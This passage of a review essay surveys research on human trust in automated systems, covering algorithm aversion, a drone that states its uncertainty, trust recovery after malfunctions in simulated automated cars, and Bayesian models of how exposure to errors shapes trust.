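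Calibration can also improve while average trust stays the same. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people learned how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases, including where it tended to fail. The descriptions could improve the decisions people made with the AI, but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it. They helped less when the failures were already obvious or when people couldn't correct them. A single trust rating might stay the same because someone who learns that Marvin is wrong about small circles should trust it less on those and more on everything else, and the two changes may cancel out.

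The claim that predictability makes up for low reliability has the least support. The assembly-line payoffs show that it can be true in principle, if the user knows the pattern and has a safe way to handle the cases the agent gets wrong. It was not true in the missile game, and low reliability may not be the only reason. Beta's errors had a known direction but could occur on any missile, so players had to watch and correct Beta constantly. An agent that hit every missile in the left third of the screen and none elsewhere would have been about as unreliable as Beta, but players could have relied on it there and aimed only at the other missiles.

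## Uncertain tasks and systems that state their uncertainty

In the missile game, the agent Epsilon never missed, so the other agents' errors were avoidable. In many other tasks, some error is unavoidable. For example, even the best possible forecast of a shop's umbrella sales next month will usually be a little wrong. One program may predict 340 sales, while another predicts 340 and adds that the figure could easily be off by 60 in either direction. The task is equally uncertain for both programs, but only the second prepares the shopkeeper for an error.

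### The first unit of error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's predictions even after seeing it outperform humans. They used "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. They noted that researchers knew very little about when and why the aversion occurs.

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) proposes that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, a forecast that is off by 2 seems much worse than a perfect one, but one that is off by 12 seems hardly worse than one off by 10.

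In later work, Dietvorst wrote this as a penalty, P(e) = e^α, where e is the size of the error and α is between 0 and 1. If α = ½, the penalty is the square root of the error. When a program is exactly right on a predictable task and a person is off by 2, the program's advantage feels like √2, or 1.41. If the task becomes less predictable and both miss by 10 more, the program is still two units closer, but its advantage feels like √12 − √10, or 0.30, about a fifth of what it was.

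The same curve makes people willing to gamble. A program that always misses by 1 has a penalty of 1. A forecaster who is exactly right half the time and misses by 3 the other half has a larger average error, 1.5, but a smaller average penalty, 0.87. Someone with this curve would choose the forecaster, even though the program has the smaller average error. If people think of a program as steady and of themselves as capable of a perfect guess, they will choose their own forecasts over the program's.

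Dietvorst and Bharti ran nine studies with 4,820 participants. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where they worked, describes several of the designs. In one, participants choosing between forecasting models would pay more to upgrade to one with a better chance of being perfect than to others with the same average performance and expected earnings.

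Other studies varied how uncertain the task was. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* gives the example of a predictable task, in which an equation determined the outcomes, and an unpredictable one, in which the outcomes were random. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The more uncertain the task, the more often they chose their own. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

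These participants had a fairly accurate view of the algorithm's average performance and still declined to use it. The studies measured choices, so they are evidence about reliance, and they show that correcting people's beliefs about a system's accuracy may not be enough to change whether they use it. In a study that Chicago Booth describes elsewhere, people who had learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst's explanation is that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better.

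A preference for variable performance may not contradict Lee and See's finding that people mind a constant fault less than an unpredictable one, because operators in the milk plant could compensate for a constant fault. But someone who receives a sales forecast that is always off by one unit, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, can't correct it, so the constant size of the error doesn't help.

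### Later tests of the theory

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 further studies, two of which directly measured how satisfaction falls as error grows. In one, about 250 people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with predictions of differing accuracy. An error of one petal lowered the rating by 2.30 points compared with an exact prediction, and each additional petal of error lowered it by at most 0.95. In the other, participants rated how happy someone else would be with a bet on a die. The first unit of error lowered the rating by 5.25 points and each additional unit lowered it by at most 0.20, perhaps because a near miss still loses the bet.

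The best test of whether the curve affects the use of algorithms involved a "number machine" that turned three input numbers into one output. Participants made 20 practice predictions and each time saw a statistical model's prediction and the right answer. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar minus ten cents for every unit of error. The model was always off by one for half of the participants, while for the rest it was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. The average error and the expected bonus from the model were therefore the same in both groups.

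Of those who saw the model that was always off by one, 36% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who saw the model that was sometimes perfect. The first group's own predictions were off by 1.77 on average during practice, and only 2% of that group had outperformed the model. However, refusing the model would cost little money. In the final round, people's own predictions missed by about 0.7 units more than the model's, a difference worth seven cents. The same share of people might not refuse a better forecast if their savings depended on it.

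Two other experiments in the paper are less decisive. About 87% of participants preferred the model that was usually exact, but in both experiments that model also had the lower average error, so people who minded every unit of error equally would have chosen it too. People also care about more than perfection. When one model was exactly right two times in ten but otherwise missed by four or eight, 92% preferred a model that always missed by one.

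Dietvorst led both sets of studies, so the newer ones are not an independent replication. Work by others suggests that far from everyone rejects algorithms. *Algorithmic Appreciation or Aversion* reports three preregistered tasks with 451 participants, who overall tended to favour algorithmic advice. How readily they accepted it depended partly on their tolerance for uncertainty and on how much its source mattered to them. This is consistent with Dietvorst and Bharti's claim that reliance falls as a task becomes less predictable, since reliance can fall without always being low. But it suggests that some people mind unpredictability much more than others, a difference that a scale of propensity to trust machines may not measure.

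If the theory is right, better technology will not solve the problem in fields such as investing, because no improvement can make the outcomes predictable. Designers can still change what users expect, for example by having the system state its uncertainty.

### A drone that gives its odds

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested how stating uncertainty affects trust. Participants watched videos of a house search from the viewpoint of someone walking through an abandoned three-storey building while a small drone scouted ahead. At the start of each floor, the drone reported whether it had detected danger. Each participant watched two searches, one with a drone that gave plain advice and one with a different drone that added a percentage, for example "clearance detected for this environment with 70% certainty".

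Both drones gave correct advice on the first floor and incorrect advice on the second. After the drone declared the second floor clear, the searcher encountered a thief or a smoking bomb, depending on the building. The thief fled, and the bomb did not explode. For half the participants, the drone then explained that a sensor had been at fault and apologized. Participants rated eight statements, such as "The drone provides good advice", on a six-point scale before the error, immediately after it, and after the advice for the third floor.

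The researchers ran the experiment first with 64 civilians aged 18 to 30 and then with 65 soldiers, all men, aged 20 to 49. The table shows average trust in both drones together at each point, and average trust in each drone across all three points.

| | Before the error | After the error | Third floor | Drone with percentages | Drone without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.36 |
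| Soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 3.54 | 3.35 |

Civilians and soldiers both had more trust in the drone that gave percentages. The difference was statistically significant in each group, with a partial η² of .11 for civilians and .09 for soldiers. This effect size is the share of the variance that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

Before the error, civilians' trust in the two drones differed by only 0.04 points. After it, they trusted the drone that stated its uncertainty as percentages more than the other by 0.43 points, and still by 0.35 on the third floor. Trust fell by about 1.5 points for the drone that stated its uncertainty and 1.9 for the one that didn't, so stating the uncertainty reduced the loss of trust by about a fifth.

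Kox and colleagues found that the percentages did not significantly reduce the drop in trust among soldiers. They discuss why the apology helped only civilians (some soldiers said afterwards that people in the army admit a misjudgement but seldom say sorry), but they don't explain why the percentages reduced the drop only among civilians.

The difference between civilians and soldiers may be due to chance. The effect of the percentages on how trust changed over time had p = .040 among civilians and p = .092 among soldiers, on either side of the conventional threshold of .05. The effect size was .051 for civilians, and the figures reported for soldiers imply about .040. We would expect results this close if the percentages worked equally well in both groups and chance put only one result below .05. The researchers didn't test the groups against each other, and the analysis of soldiers seems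 to have included only about 60 of the 65.

If the difference is real, the soldiers' experience could explain it. People who train with scouts and sensors may assume that "clear" means "probably clear", even when no one gives a figure. The soldiers' trust started a little lower than the civilians' and fell a little less, which fits this idea. But the soldiers were older on average, all male, and recruited through the Ministry of Defence rather than through social media and survey exchanges, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of military training.

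The soldiers also answered a propensity-to-trust questionnaire. Their scores correlated with their trust before the error, at .40 for the drone that gave percentages and .28 for the other drone. So a general tendency to trust automation again had a modest influence on initial trust in a particular machine. The researchers didn't report whether the scores predicted how far trust fell.

### Why an expected error does less damage

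An error lowers trust to the extent that it tells the user something new. Suppose a searcher believes there is a 90% chance that her drone is sound and a 10% chance that it is defective, in which case it is wrong half the time. When a sound drone simply announces that a floor is clear, she expects it to be wrong one time in twenty. Then a thief appears. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the drone is sound is now

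(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.47.

If the drone had given its certainty as 70%, she would have expected a sound drone to be wrong three times in ten. Using 0.3 instead of 0.05 in the same calculation puts her confidence that the drone is sound at 0.84. The error hardly changes her confidence in this case, because it is roughly what she would expect from a sound drone. The unforeseen error cuts it almost in half, because such mistakes are rare in sound drones and common in defective ones.

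The participants' trust in the drone with percentages fell much further than this. They may not have taken the figures literally. If they had, they should have expected a mistake, because certainties of 80%, 70% and 75% imply a 58% chance of at least one mistake in three pieces of advice, if the mistakes are independent. A smoking bomb may also have alarmed people whatever the odds. The questionnaire also included statements such as "The drone cares about my wellbeing", which have little to do with probability.

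Someone other than the system can also lead people to expect errors. Kox and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people who were told beforehand that a task was difficult for a robot judged it less harshly when it failed. Advance information about an automated car's limits works the same way. The perfect automation schema has the opposite effect, because it makes every error unexpected. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* cites this schema as one cause of algorithm aversion.

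People may stop using a system even if they foresaw its errors. Psychologists who study learning distinguish expected uncertainty, where a person knows that a rule often fails, from unexpected uncertainty, where a rule that normally works suddenly fails. Chang, Seong and Yi (2025) write in *Neural correspondence to spectrum of environmental uncertainty in multiple-cue probability judgment system* that rare failures are more jarring, but people tend to stay with the rule after them and look for another one when failures are frequent.

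Chang and colleagues had people predict from five arrows whether a light bulb would appear on the left or the right. The arrows were misleading in 0%, 10% or 50% of 60 trials. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity suggested a lighter load on memory when the arrows were unreliable, which the researchers interpret as people making less use of the system's rules. They didn't measure trust, but the experiment illustrates that people will ignore a machine that is wrong often enough, even when its errors no longer surprise them, so forecasting a failure protects trust after a single error but doesn't make up for frequent ones.

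### Stated uncertainty and reliance

The house search measured only what people thought of the drones, since the participants watched videos and had no decisions to make. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance. People estimated the price of a home, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimate. Reliance was measured by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's advice as a share of the distance between that advice and their first estimate. Someone who starts at $400,000, receives advice of $500,000 and settles on $450,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

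Reliance fell as the stated uncertainty rose. In the second of two experiments, 80 Americans each priced 16 apartments. Some saw only the AI's price range. Others also saw how much of the uncertainty came from natural price variability and from gaps in the AI's knowledge, each rated on a four-step scale from very low to very high. When both were very low and a person's first estimate lay outside the AI's range, the expected weight on the AI's advice was 0.83. Very high price variability lowered this weight by 0.27, and very large gaps in the AI's knowledge lowered it by 0.24, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

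People arguably should have treated the two kinds of uncertainty differently. If the AI has seen few apartments like this one, a person who knows the neighbourhood has good reason to favour her own estimate. If apartment prices are erratic, her estimate suffers as much as the AI's, so she has no reason to rely on it more. Participants reduced their reliance on the AI by about the same amount in both cases, much as Dietvorst and Bharti's participants turned to their own forecasts when nobody could have forecast well. In Holstein and colleagues' first experiment, people reacted slightly more to gaps in the AI's knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .081).

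Relying less on an automated system can be appropriate when the system is performing poorly. Kox and colleagues describe a 2013 driving experiment in which people who could see an automated car's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks than people who could not, but took over faster when they had to. They relied on the car more when it was driving well and less when it wasn't, a difference that their average reliance would hide.

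Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and their users often can't check the answer. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

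Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that the default wording of models' explanations didn't match the models' accuracy. People who read these explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct, and longer explanations made them more confident without being more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

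Stating uncertainty raised trust in the drone in the house search but lowered people's confidence in the search engine. Timing probably explains much of this difference. The percentages did not increase civilians' trust in the drone until they had seen it make a mistake, which showed that the warning was justified. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn whether the answer was wrong, and so may never see that the hedge was justified. A company that judges its chatbot by users' immediate ratings therefore has some reason to make its answers sound more certain than they are.

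### A system that always hedges

A company could also make the opposite mistake and attach the same warning to every answer, since that is the easiest way to protect a product's reputation if warnings reduce the trust lost after an error. In the searcher's calculation, a drone that always reported 70% certainty would lose little trust after any single mistake, even if it couldn't tell a safe floor from a dangerous one. It would also gain less trust from its successes, because a correct answer is weaker evidence of quality when the stated certainty is lower.

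A drone that states the same confidence for every room may be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it scouts 100 rooms, states 70% confidence in each report, and is right about 70 of them. A second drone is also right about 70, but it states 90% confidence for half the rooms and 50% for the other half, and both figures are accurate. A searcher has time to check 50 rooms and finds every mistake in the rooms she checks. With the first drone, she has to pick rooms at random, and about 15 mistakes remain in the rooms she skips. With the second, she checks the rooms marked 50%, and about five mistakes remain.

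The house search could not have distinguished these two drones, because the percentages ranged only from 70 to 80, each drone made one visible mistake, and participants never had to choose which rooms to check. It did show that civilians were more forgiving of a drone that had stated some uncertainty. Whether that forgiveness was warranted depends on whether the drone's 80% warnings would have been right more often than its 70% warnings. Establishing that would take many more than three pieces of advice.

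## First drives in an automated car: how trust falls after a fault and recovers

By the end of the house search, people had regained only a third to a half of the trust they had lost in the drones. In 2019, researchers at Ulm University in Germany published two driving-simulator experiments that tracked trust for longer after a fault. Participants rode in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway, and rated their trust in it 12 times in the first experiment and 11 times in the second.

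The car had Level 3 automation. It steered, controlled its speed and overtook other vehicles. The driver could do something else while the car drove, but had to take over when it signalled.

### A fault halfway through the drive

Thirty-one people, with an average age of 24, took part in the first experiment. While the car drove, they played Tetris on a tablet and could win a prize for a high score, but an accident or a traffic violation would reset the score to zero. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a shortened version of Jian's checklist.

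The drive had two kinds of interruption. In a take-over request, the car reached a limit its designers had planned for and prompted the driver to take control for a short stretch. In a malfunction, the car gave a visual and an audible signal, switched on its right indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The driver then drove by hand until the automation became available again. All 31 drivers had two take-over requests, but only 16 had a malfunction in the main drive.

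| When drivers rated their trust | No malfunction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before any driving | 4.61 | 4.58 |
| After practice | 4.88 | 5.04 |
| First pause | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| Second pause | 5.51 | 5.53 |
| After the first take-over request | 5.21 | 5.35 |
| Third pause | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| Fourth pause, just after the malfunction | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| Fifth pause | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| Sixth pause | 5.64 | 5.84 |
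| Seventh pause | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| After the second take-over request | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| After the automation resumed | 5.02 | 5.50 |

Trust tended to rise while the car drove well. The malfunction lowered it by 0.63 points, but by the next pause it was slightly higher than before the fault. The first take-over request also lowered trust, but by less. Average trust across both groups fell from 5.52 to 5.28, then returned to 5.52.

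The questionnaire may have caused part of the fall in trust after the malfunction. At that pause, drivers answered seven statements about trust instead of the usual five, and extra questions about the car's reliability, predictability and competence. The researchers suggest that the extra questions made people more critical. Drivers who had no malfunction also gave slightly lower ratings at that point, by 0.11, so the malfunction itself probably accounts for about half a point of the fall.

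Trust did not recover after the second take-over request. However, drivers gave only one more rating, again on the longer questionnaire, so we can't tell whether the drop was lasting or the experiment ended too soon to show a recovery.

### Drivers who knew what could go wrong

In the second experiment, the researchers left out the take-over requests and varied what 47 drivers knew about malfunctions. Some heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Others learned that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. This second group also heard in detail what the car would then do and experienced a malfunction during practice. About half the drivers in each group then had a malfunction in the main drive.

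| Group | After practice | Before the malfunction | Just after it | Next pause | End of drive | Overall rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief information, no malfunction | 5.66 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.03 |
| Brief information, malfunction | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 | 5.45 |
| Detailed information, no malfunction | 5.13 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 | 5.81 |
| Detailed information, malfunction | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 | 5.81 |

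Drivers with brief information lost 0.47 points of trust after the malfunction and had regained nearly all of it by the next pause. Drivers with detailed information lost only 0.08 points, a smaller drop than among drivers with the same information who had no malfunction. The warning also did little to reduce trust at the start. After practice, drivers with detailed information averaged 5.19 and those with brief information 5.33, a difference that was not significant.

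This fits the reason suggested for the drones that gave their odds, which was that an error reduces trust less when people already expect it. But the well-informed drivers had both rehearsed the malfunction and been told its cause, and either might have protected their trust. The first experiment suggests that the explanation mattered more. Everyone in it had experienced a malfunction during practice without learning the cause, and trust still fell when another occurred.

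The evidence for this protection is weak. The two groups that had a malfunction contained 11 and 12 people. The researchers tested each group's ratings separately and did not report a direct comparison between them. They found a significant dip and recovery in one group (p = .039) but not the other (p = .199). Jieun Lee's larger driving experiment found no significant benefit from similar information, but trust fell so little in that experiment that there was little decline to prevent.

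Experiencing a system's limits may also affect trust differently from hearing about them. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people made five simulated city drives over 9 to 13 days. The car issued five take-over requests per drive to one group and none to the other. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.21 in the group that received requests and 3.54 in the group that didn't. But the groups came from separate studies, and their trust already differed significantly before the first drive, so the take-over requests can't explain the whole gap.

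### What a single questionnaire would have shown

At the end of the main drive in the Ulm researchers' first experiment, trust averaged 5.99 among drivers who had experienced a malfunction and 5.72 among those who had not, a difference that was not significant. If the researchers had asked about trust only then, they would have concluded that the malfunction had no effect on it.

Only a comparison with the same drivers' earlier ratings shows the fall in trust. Immediately after the malfunction, the two groups' average ratings differed by just 0.16 (5.06 and 5.22), because the drivers who had the malfunction happened to trust the car more beforehand.

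In the second experiment, among drivers with brief information, those who later had a malfunction already gave a lower overall rating than the rest after practice, by 0.71. Afterwards, the gap was 0.58, with an average of 5.45 for drivers who had a malfunction and 6.03 for the others. A single questionnaire given only then could have led to the opposite mistake, blaming the malfunction for a gap that existed before it.

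A trust score taken at the end of a drive can miss a fall that drivers have already recovered from, or record one that might have proved temporary, depending on when the fault occurs. In the last of five drives, Nkusi and colleagues had the car approach a construction barrier without braking or giving any warning. Trust fell, and the study ended before drivers had a chance to regain it.

### Why trust came back

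Trust may have recovered because drivers saw the car perform well after the fault. In Lee and Moray's equation, trust moves back towards its old level once the machine works properly again. But the recovery at Ulm was surprisingly fast if drivers judged the car only by its record. A car that malfunctioned on one overtaking manoeuvre in seven would still complete the next one about 86% of the time, so one success is weak evidence about whether the fault will return.

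Trust probably recovered partly because the malfunction was harmless. The car warned the driver and stopped safely, which may even have reassured people who had wondered what a failure would be like. The Ulm researchers had predicted a full recovery specifically for a low-risk malfunction, and noted that such a malfunction can reduce uncertainty about how a system behaves.

Trust can also recover without a safe stop. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested 40 drivers with a rougher fault, in which the car swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. The fault happened twice, early in the drive for half of the drivers and late for the rest. The experimenters asked drivers over an intercom, eight times per drive, how much they trusted the system at that moment.

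Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early fault and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Among drivers who had the early fault, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve and later recovered fully. These drivers watched the road more closely after the fault and then went back to their earlier habits, so their reliance on the car recovered along with their trust ratings.

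The similar effect of early and late faults may not contradict Hoff and Bashir's claim that early errors do more harm, because even the "early" fault came in the third drive, after about half an hour of automated driving. Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so the fault would have been early only if drivers treated the new version as a new machine.

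Drivers in a simulator also know that a fault can't injure them. Ebinger and colleagues tried to create a sense of risk in another drive, with heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and a threat to withhold half of the participants' pay. Average trust in that drive was 3.77 on the seven-point scale, compared with 5.72 in a sunny drive without swerves. Drivers also took control more often (3.3 times versus 1.3) and spent less time watching videos (27% versus 42%).

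People in a simulator therefore respond to signs of risk, but the slight swerves were also poor driving, so the lower trust was not a response to danger alone. The drive in which trust recovered had none of the added risks. None of these experiments shows whether people would regain trust as quickly after a near-collision in a real car.

Time away from a car also does not seem enough to raise trust. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, trust slipped slightly during breaks of a day or two between drives. None of those breaks followed an unannounced fault, so the result is only suggestive. An experimenter could separate the explanations by letting some drivers see more good driving after a malfunction while others waited, and by varying whether the malfunction ended in a safe stop or a simulated collision.

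The reason trust recovers matters because drivers can regain more trust than the car's driving justifies. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on cars that converse with their drivers, raises the possibility that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore acceptance before the driving improves. In that case, a rising trust score would be a sign that drivers trust the car too much.

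### Reliability, wording and warnings

Two more experiments from 2025 compared a car's performance with what people heard about it. Li, Ye and colleagues, in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, had 30 people approach a foggy intersection 16 times in a simulated car. The car reported whether a pedestrian was ahead and recommended braking or driving on. Participants then had seven seconds to choose. The recommendations were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group.

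Average trust fell with reliability, from 4.05 to 3.40 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. Participants followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the recommendations, almost exactly the share that were correct. They could see the road for themselves and made the right choice in 98% of trials. Those with the least reliable system still gave it a middling trust score, perhaps because its mistakes seldom had consequences.

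Before each trial, participants read a description of the system's reliability, which Li and colleagues worded as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. The wording made no significant difference. But the description always matched the actual reliability of the system each group used, so the differences in trust between groups may partly reflect what participants had read.

The experiment also compared empty intersections, where the car might give a false alarm, with intersections where it might miss a pedestrian. Trust averaged 3.57 at the empty intersections and 3.46 at the others. Li and colleagues call this difference significant, but they report the same test statistic for it as for the effect of wording, which was not significant. They also analysed the 480 trials as if each came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The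 experiment is therefore poor evidence about which type of error does more harm, although it is good evidence about reliability.

In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people a self-driving car in action. Beforehand, they told one group that such cars crash more often per mile than human drivers do, and another that human error causes most serious crashes. A third group received no information. Dispositional trust was about the same in all three groups before the information was given (η² = .016, or 1.6% of the variance), but learned trust differed greatly afterwards (η² = .426, or about 43%).

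This contrast doesn't show that the information changed learned trust but not dispositional trust. The researchers measured dispositional trust only before giving the information, when the randomly assigned groups should have been alike.

Participants then watched videos of two real rides. In one the car drove flawlessly, and in the other it could not get through a construction zone and received wrong guidance from its remote support team. Good driving raised trust by 1.84 points on a seven-point scale, while the earlier information had no significant effect (−0.04). The statistical model adjusted for learned trust, so it could have hidden an effect that the information had through learned trust. But the unadjusted averages show a similar pattern. After the faulty ride, trust averaged 3.22 among people who had heard about the risks and 3.49 among those who had heard about the benefits. After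 the good ride, it averaged 5.12 and 5.35.

### One car and automated driving as a whole

The Ulm experiments show how trust in one car changes over a single drive. The researchers did not report whether drivers' opinion of automated cars in general fell after the malfunction and, if so, whether it recovered.

Li and colleagues came close to testing whether distrust of one system spreads to automated driving as a class. Between trials, they told participants that the next car had a system from a different supplier, so that earlier results would not affect the next rating. If participants still trusted a new supplier's system less after another supplier's had failed, that would be evidence that distrust had spread. The researchers did not report whether this happened.

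Avetisyan and colleagues measured what they call learned trust after giving participants information about automated vehicles. This was general trust in automated vehicles as a group, since participants had not yet seen a particular one. A few statistics and a video changed it substantially. Participants did not answer that questionnaire again after the two rides, so we don't know whether a bad ride in one car would have lowered it further.

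The type of fault may affect how far distrust spreads. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* describes 38 people whose simulated car displayed a ransomware attack and, separately, failed to show its turn signals. Trust fell more after the ransomware. The paper suggests that some of the low scores could reflect distrust of automated driving itself. That would make sense for ransomware, since hackers could attack any connected car, but low scores for one car don't establish it.

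Public attitudes to automated driving also vary with the kind of automation. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned, fully self-driving cars. Over the same years, according to the AAA Foundation (2026), which published the research, drivers came to trust Level 2 systems more, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. The survey trends can't show whether a fault in a car people had used changed their attitudes. An experiment could test this by asking drivers about both the car they were using and automated cars in general before a fault, just after it, and again once trust in that car had returned.

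## Short tests with few errors: how limited exposure hides the response

Asking drivers about their trust before and after a fault is useful only if they encounter one. Many automated systems fail rarely, and most laboratory sessions are short, so participants may see one error or none. Three other features of a study can hide how trust responds to errors. The system's reliability may never change, so the study can't show whether trust changes with it. Researchers may ask about trust only once, after it has recovered. Or participants may be able to check every answer themselves, so their behavior doesn't depend on trusting the system.

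### How many people see an error

If a system gets each trial right with probability r and its errors are independent, a user will see no errors in n trials with probability r^n and at least one error with probability 1 − r^n.

| Reliability | 10 trials | 40 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 40% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 33% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 4% | 26% |

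At 99% reliability, only about a third of users see any error in 40 trials. If each of those users loses 12 points of trust on a 100-point scale, average trust in the whole group falls by only about 4 points, because the other two thirds saw no errors. A researcher who reports only the average would describe a mild response to errors, although everyone who saw one responded strongly.

Researchers can guarantee errors by scripting them, but a short test with even one error can't represent a very reliable system. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed each participant 14 images, so a single error made the classifier about 93% accurate. A test of that length could imitate a 99% accurate classifier only by showing no errors.

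*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how exposure and the noticeability of errors affect the sensitivity and calibration of people's estimates. Someone who rates a 70% reliable aid at 50% and a 90% reliable one at 70% is sensitive to the difference between them but badly calibrated, since both estimates are 20 points too low. A study with only one level of reliability can measure calibration but not sensitivity.

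### How experience outweighs a first impression

Exposure also affects how much of a person's general trust shows in her rating of a specific system. Bayesian updating gives a simple model of this. Suppose a user believes that a system has a fixed but unknown reliability r. A Beta distribution can describe her beliefs about r before she uses the system, with a density proportional to

r^(α−1) × (1 − r)^(β−1).

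The mean of this distribution, α/(α + β), is her initial estimate. The sum α + β is the weight of her prior belief, measured in trials. She then sees s successes and f errors. For a given r, the probability of that record is proportional to r^s × (1 − r)^f. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the two expressions, which gives

r^(α+s−1) × (1 − r)^(β+f−1).

This is another Beta distribution, so updating only requires counting. She adds each success to α and each error to β, and her new estimate is

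(α + s)/(α + β + s + f).

An estimate of reliability is a belief, which Lee and See would distinguish from trust, but the model is still informative about trust if trust closely follows that belief. For example, two users might each give their prior belief a weight of 10 trials. The trusting user starts with an estimate of 0.8 (α = 8, β = 2) and the wary user with 0.6 (α = 6, β = 4). Both then use the same system, which is right nine times in ten.

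| | Trusting user | Wary user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After 9 successes in 10 trials | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| After 81 successes in 90 trials | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

After n trials, the prior belief makes up 10/(10 + n) of the estimate, which is half after 10 trials and a tenth after 90. A researcher who stopped after 10 trials would therefore find that general trust considerably affected trust in this system, while one who continued to 90 would find almost no effect.

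An error also lowers trust less after more trials. One further error after 10 trials takes the trusting user from 17/20 to 17/21, a drop of 4 percentage points. After 90 trials, it takes her from 89/100 to 89/101, a drop of less than 1 point. A longer study is more likely to include an error, but each error should lower trust less.

Real users may keep their first impressions longer than this. In a later experiment with an AI assistant, people updated at about half the Bayesian rate. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also suggests that general trust can persist. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct, then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.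 The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

After 40 trials, people who had scored one point higher on a propensity-to-trust scale still trusted the aid 0.45 points more. If initial trust had risen point for point with propensity, this would imply a prior weight of about 33 trials rather than 10, since 33/(33 + 40) is 0.45. Some people may give high ratings on every scale, which would exaggerate the figure. The result still contrasts with Drzakowski's luggage study, where disposition was almost unrelated to trust after 20 minutes of use.

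### When the user suspects a change

The Beta-Binomial model treats the system's reliability as constant, so it gives an old trial as much weight as a new one. If a user suspects that an update or a broken sensor has changed the system, its old record is less useful for predicting how it will perform now.

Suppose the trusting user has seen 90 correct answers in a row, which puts her estimate at 0.98. If she is sure the system has not changed, one error costs her about 1 point. But suppose she allows a 1% chance that it has just broken, and expects a broken system to be wrong half the time. After the error, the probability that it is broken is

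(0.01 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.20.

The user's estimate of the system's reliability falls by about 10 points. If she had seen 81 successes in 90 trials and had the same suspicion that the system had changed, one more error would have lowered her estimate by only about 2 points, because she was used to errors from that system. After a clean record, an error can therefore reduce trust very little or unusually sharply, depending on whether the user thinks the system could have changed.

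This may explain the first-failure effect, which Wickens and Xu proposed in 2002: the first failure lowers trust and reliance more than later failures do. They thought the effect would depend largely on what people had heard about the system beforehand. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, called the evidence limited and cited one study for the effect and one against it. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues can't settle the question because all their participants saw at least one error.

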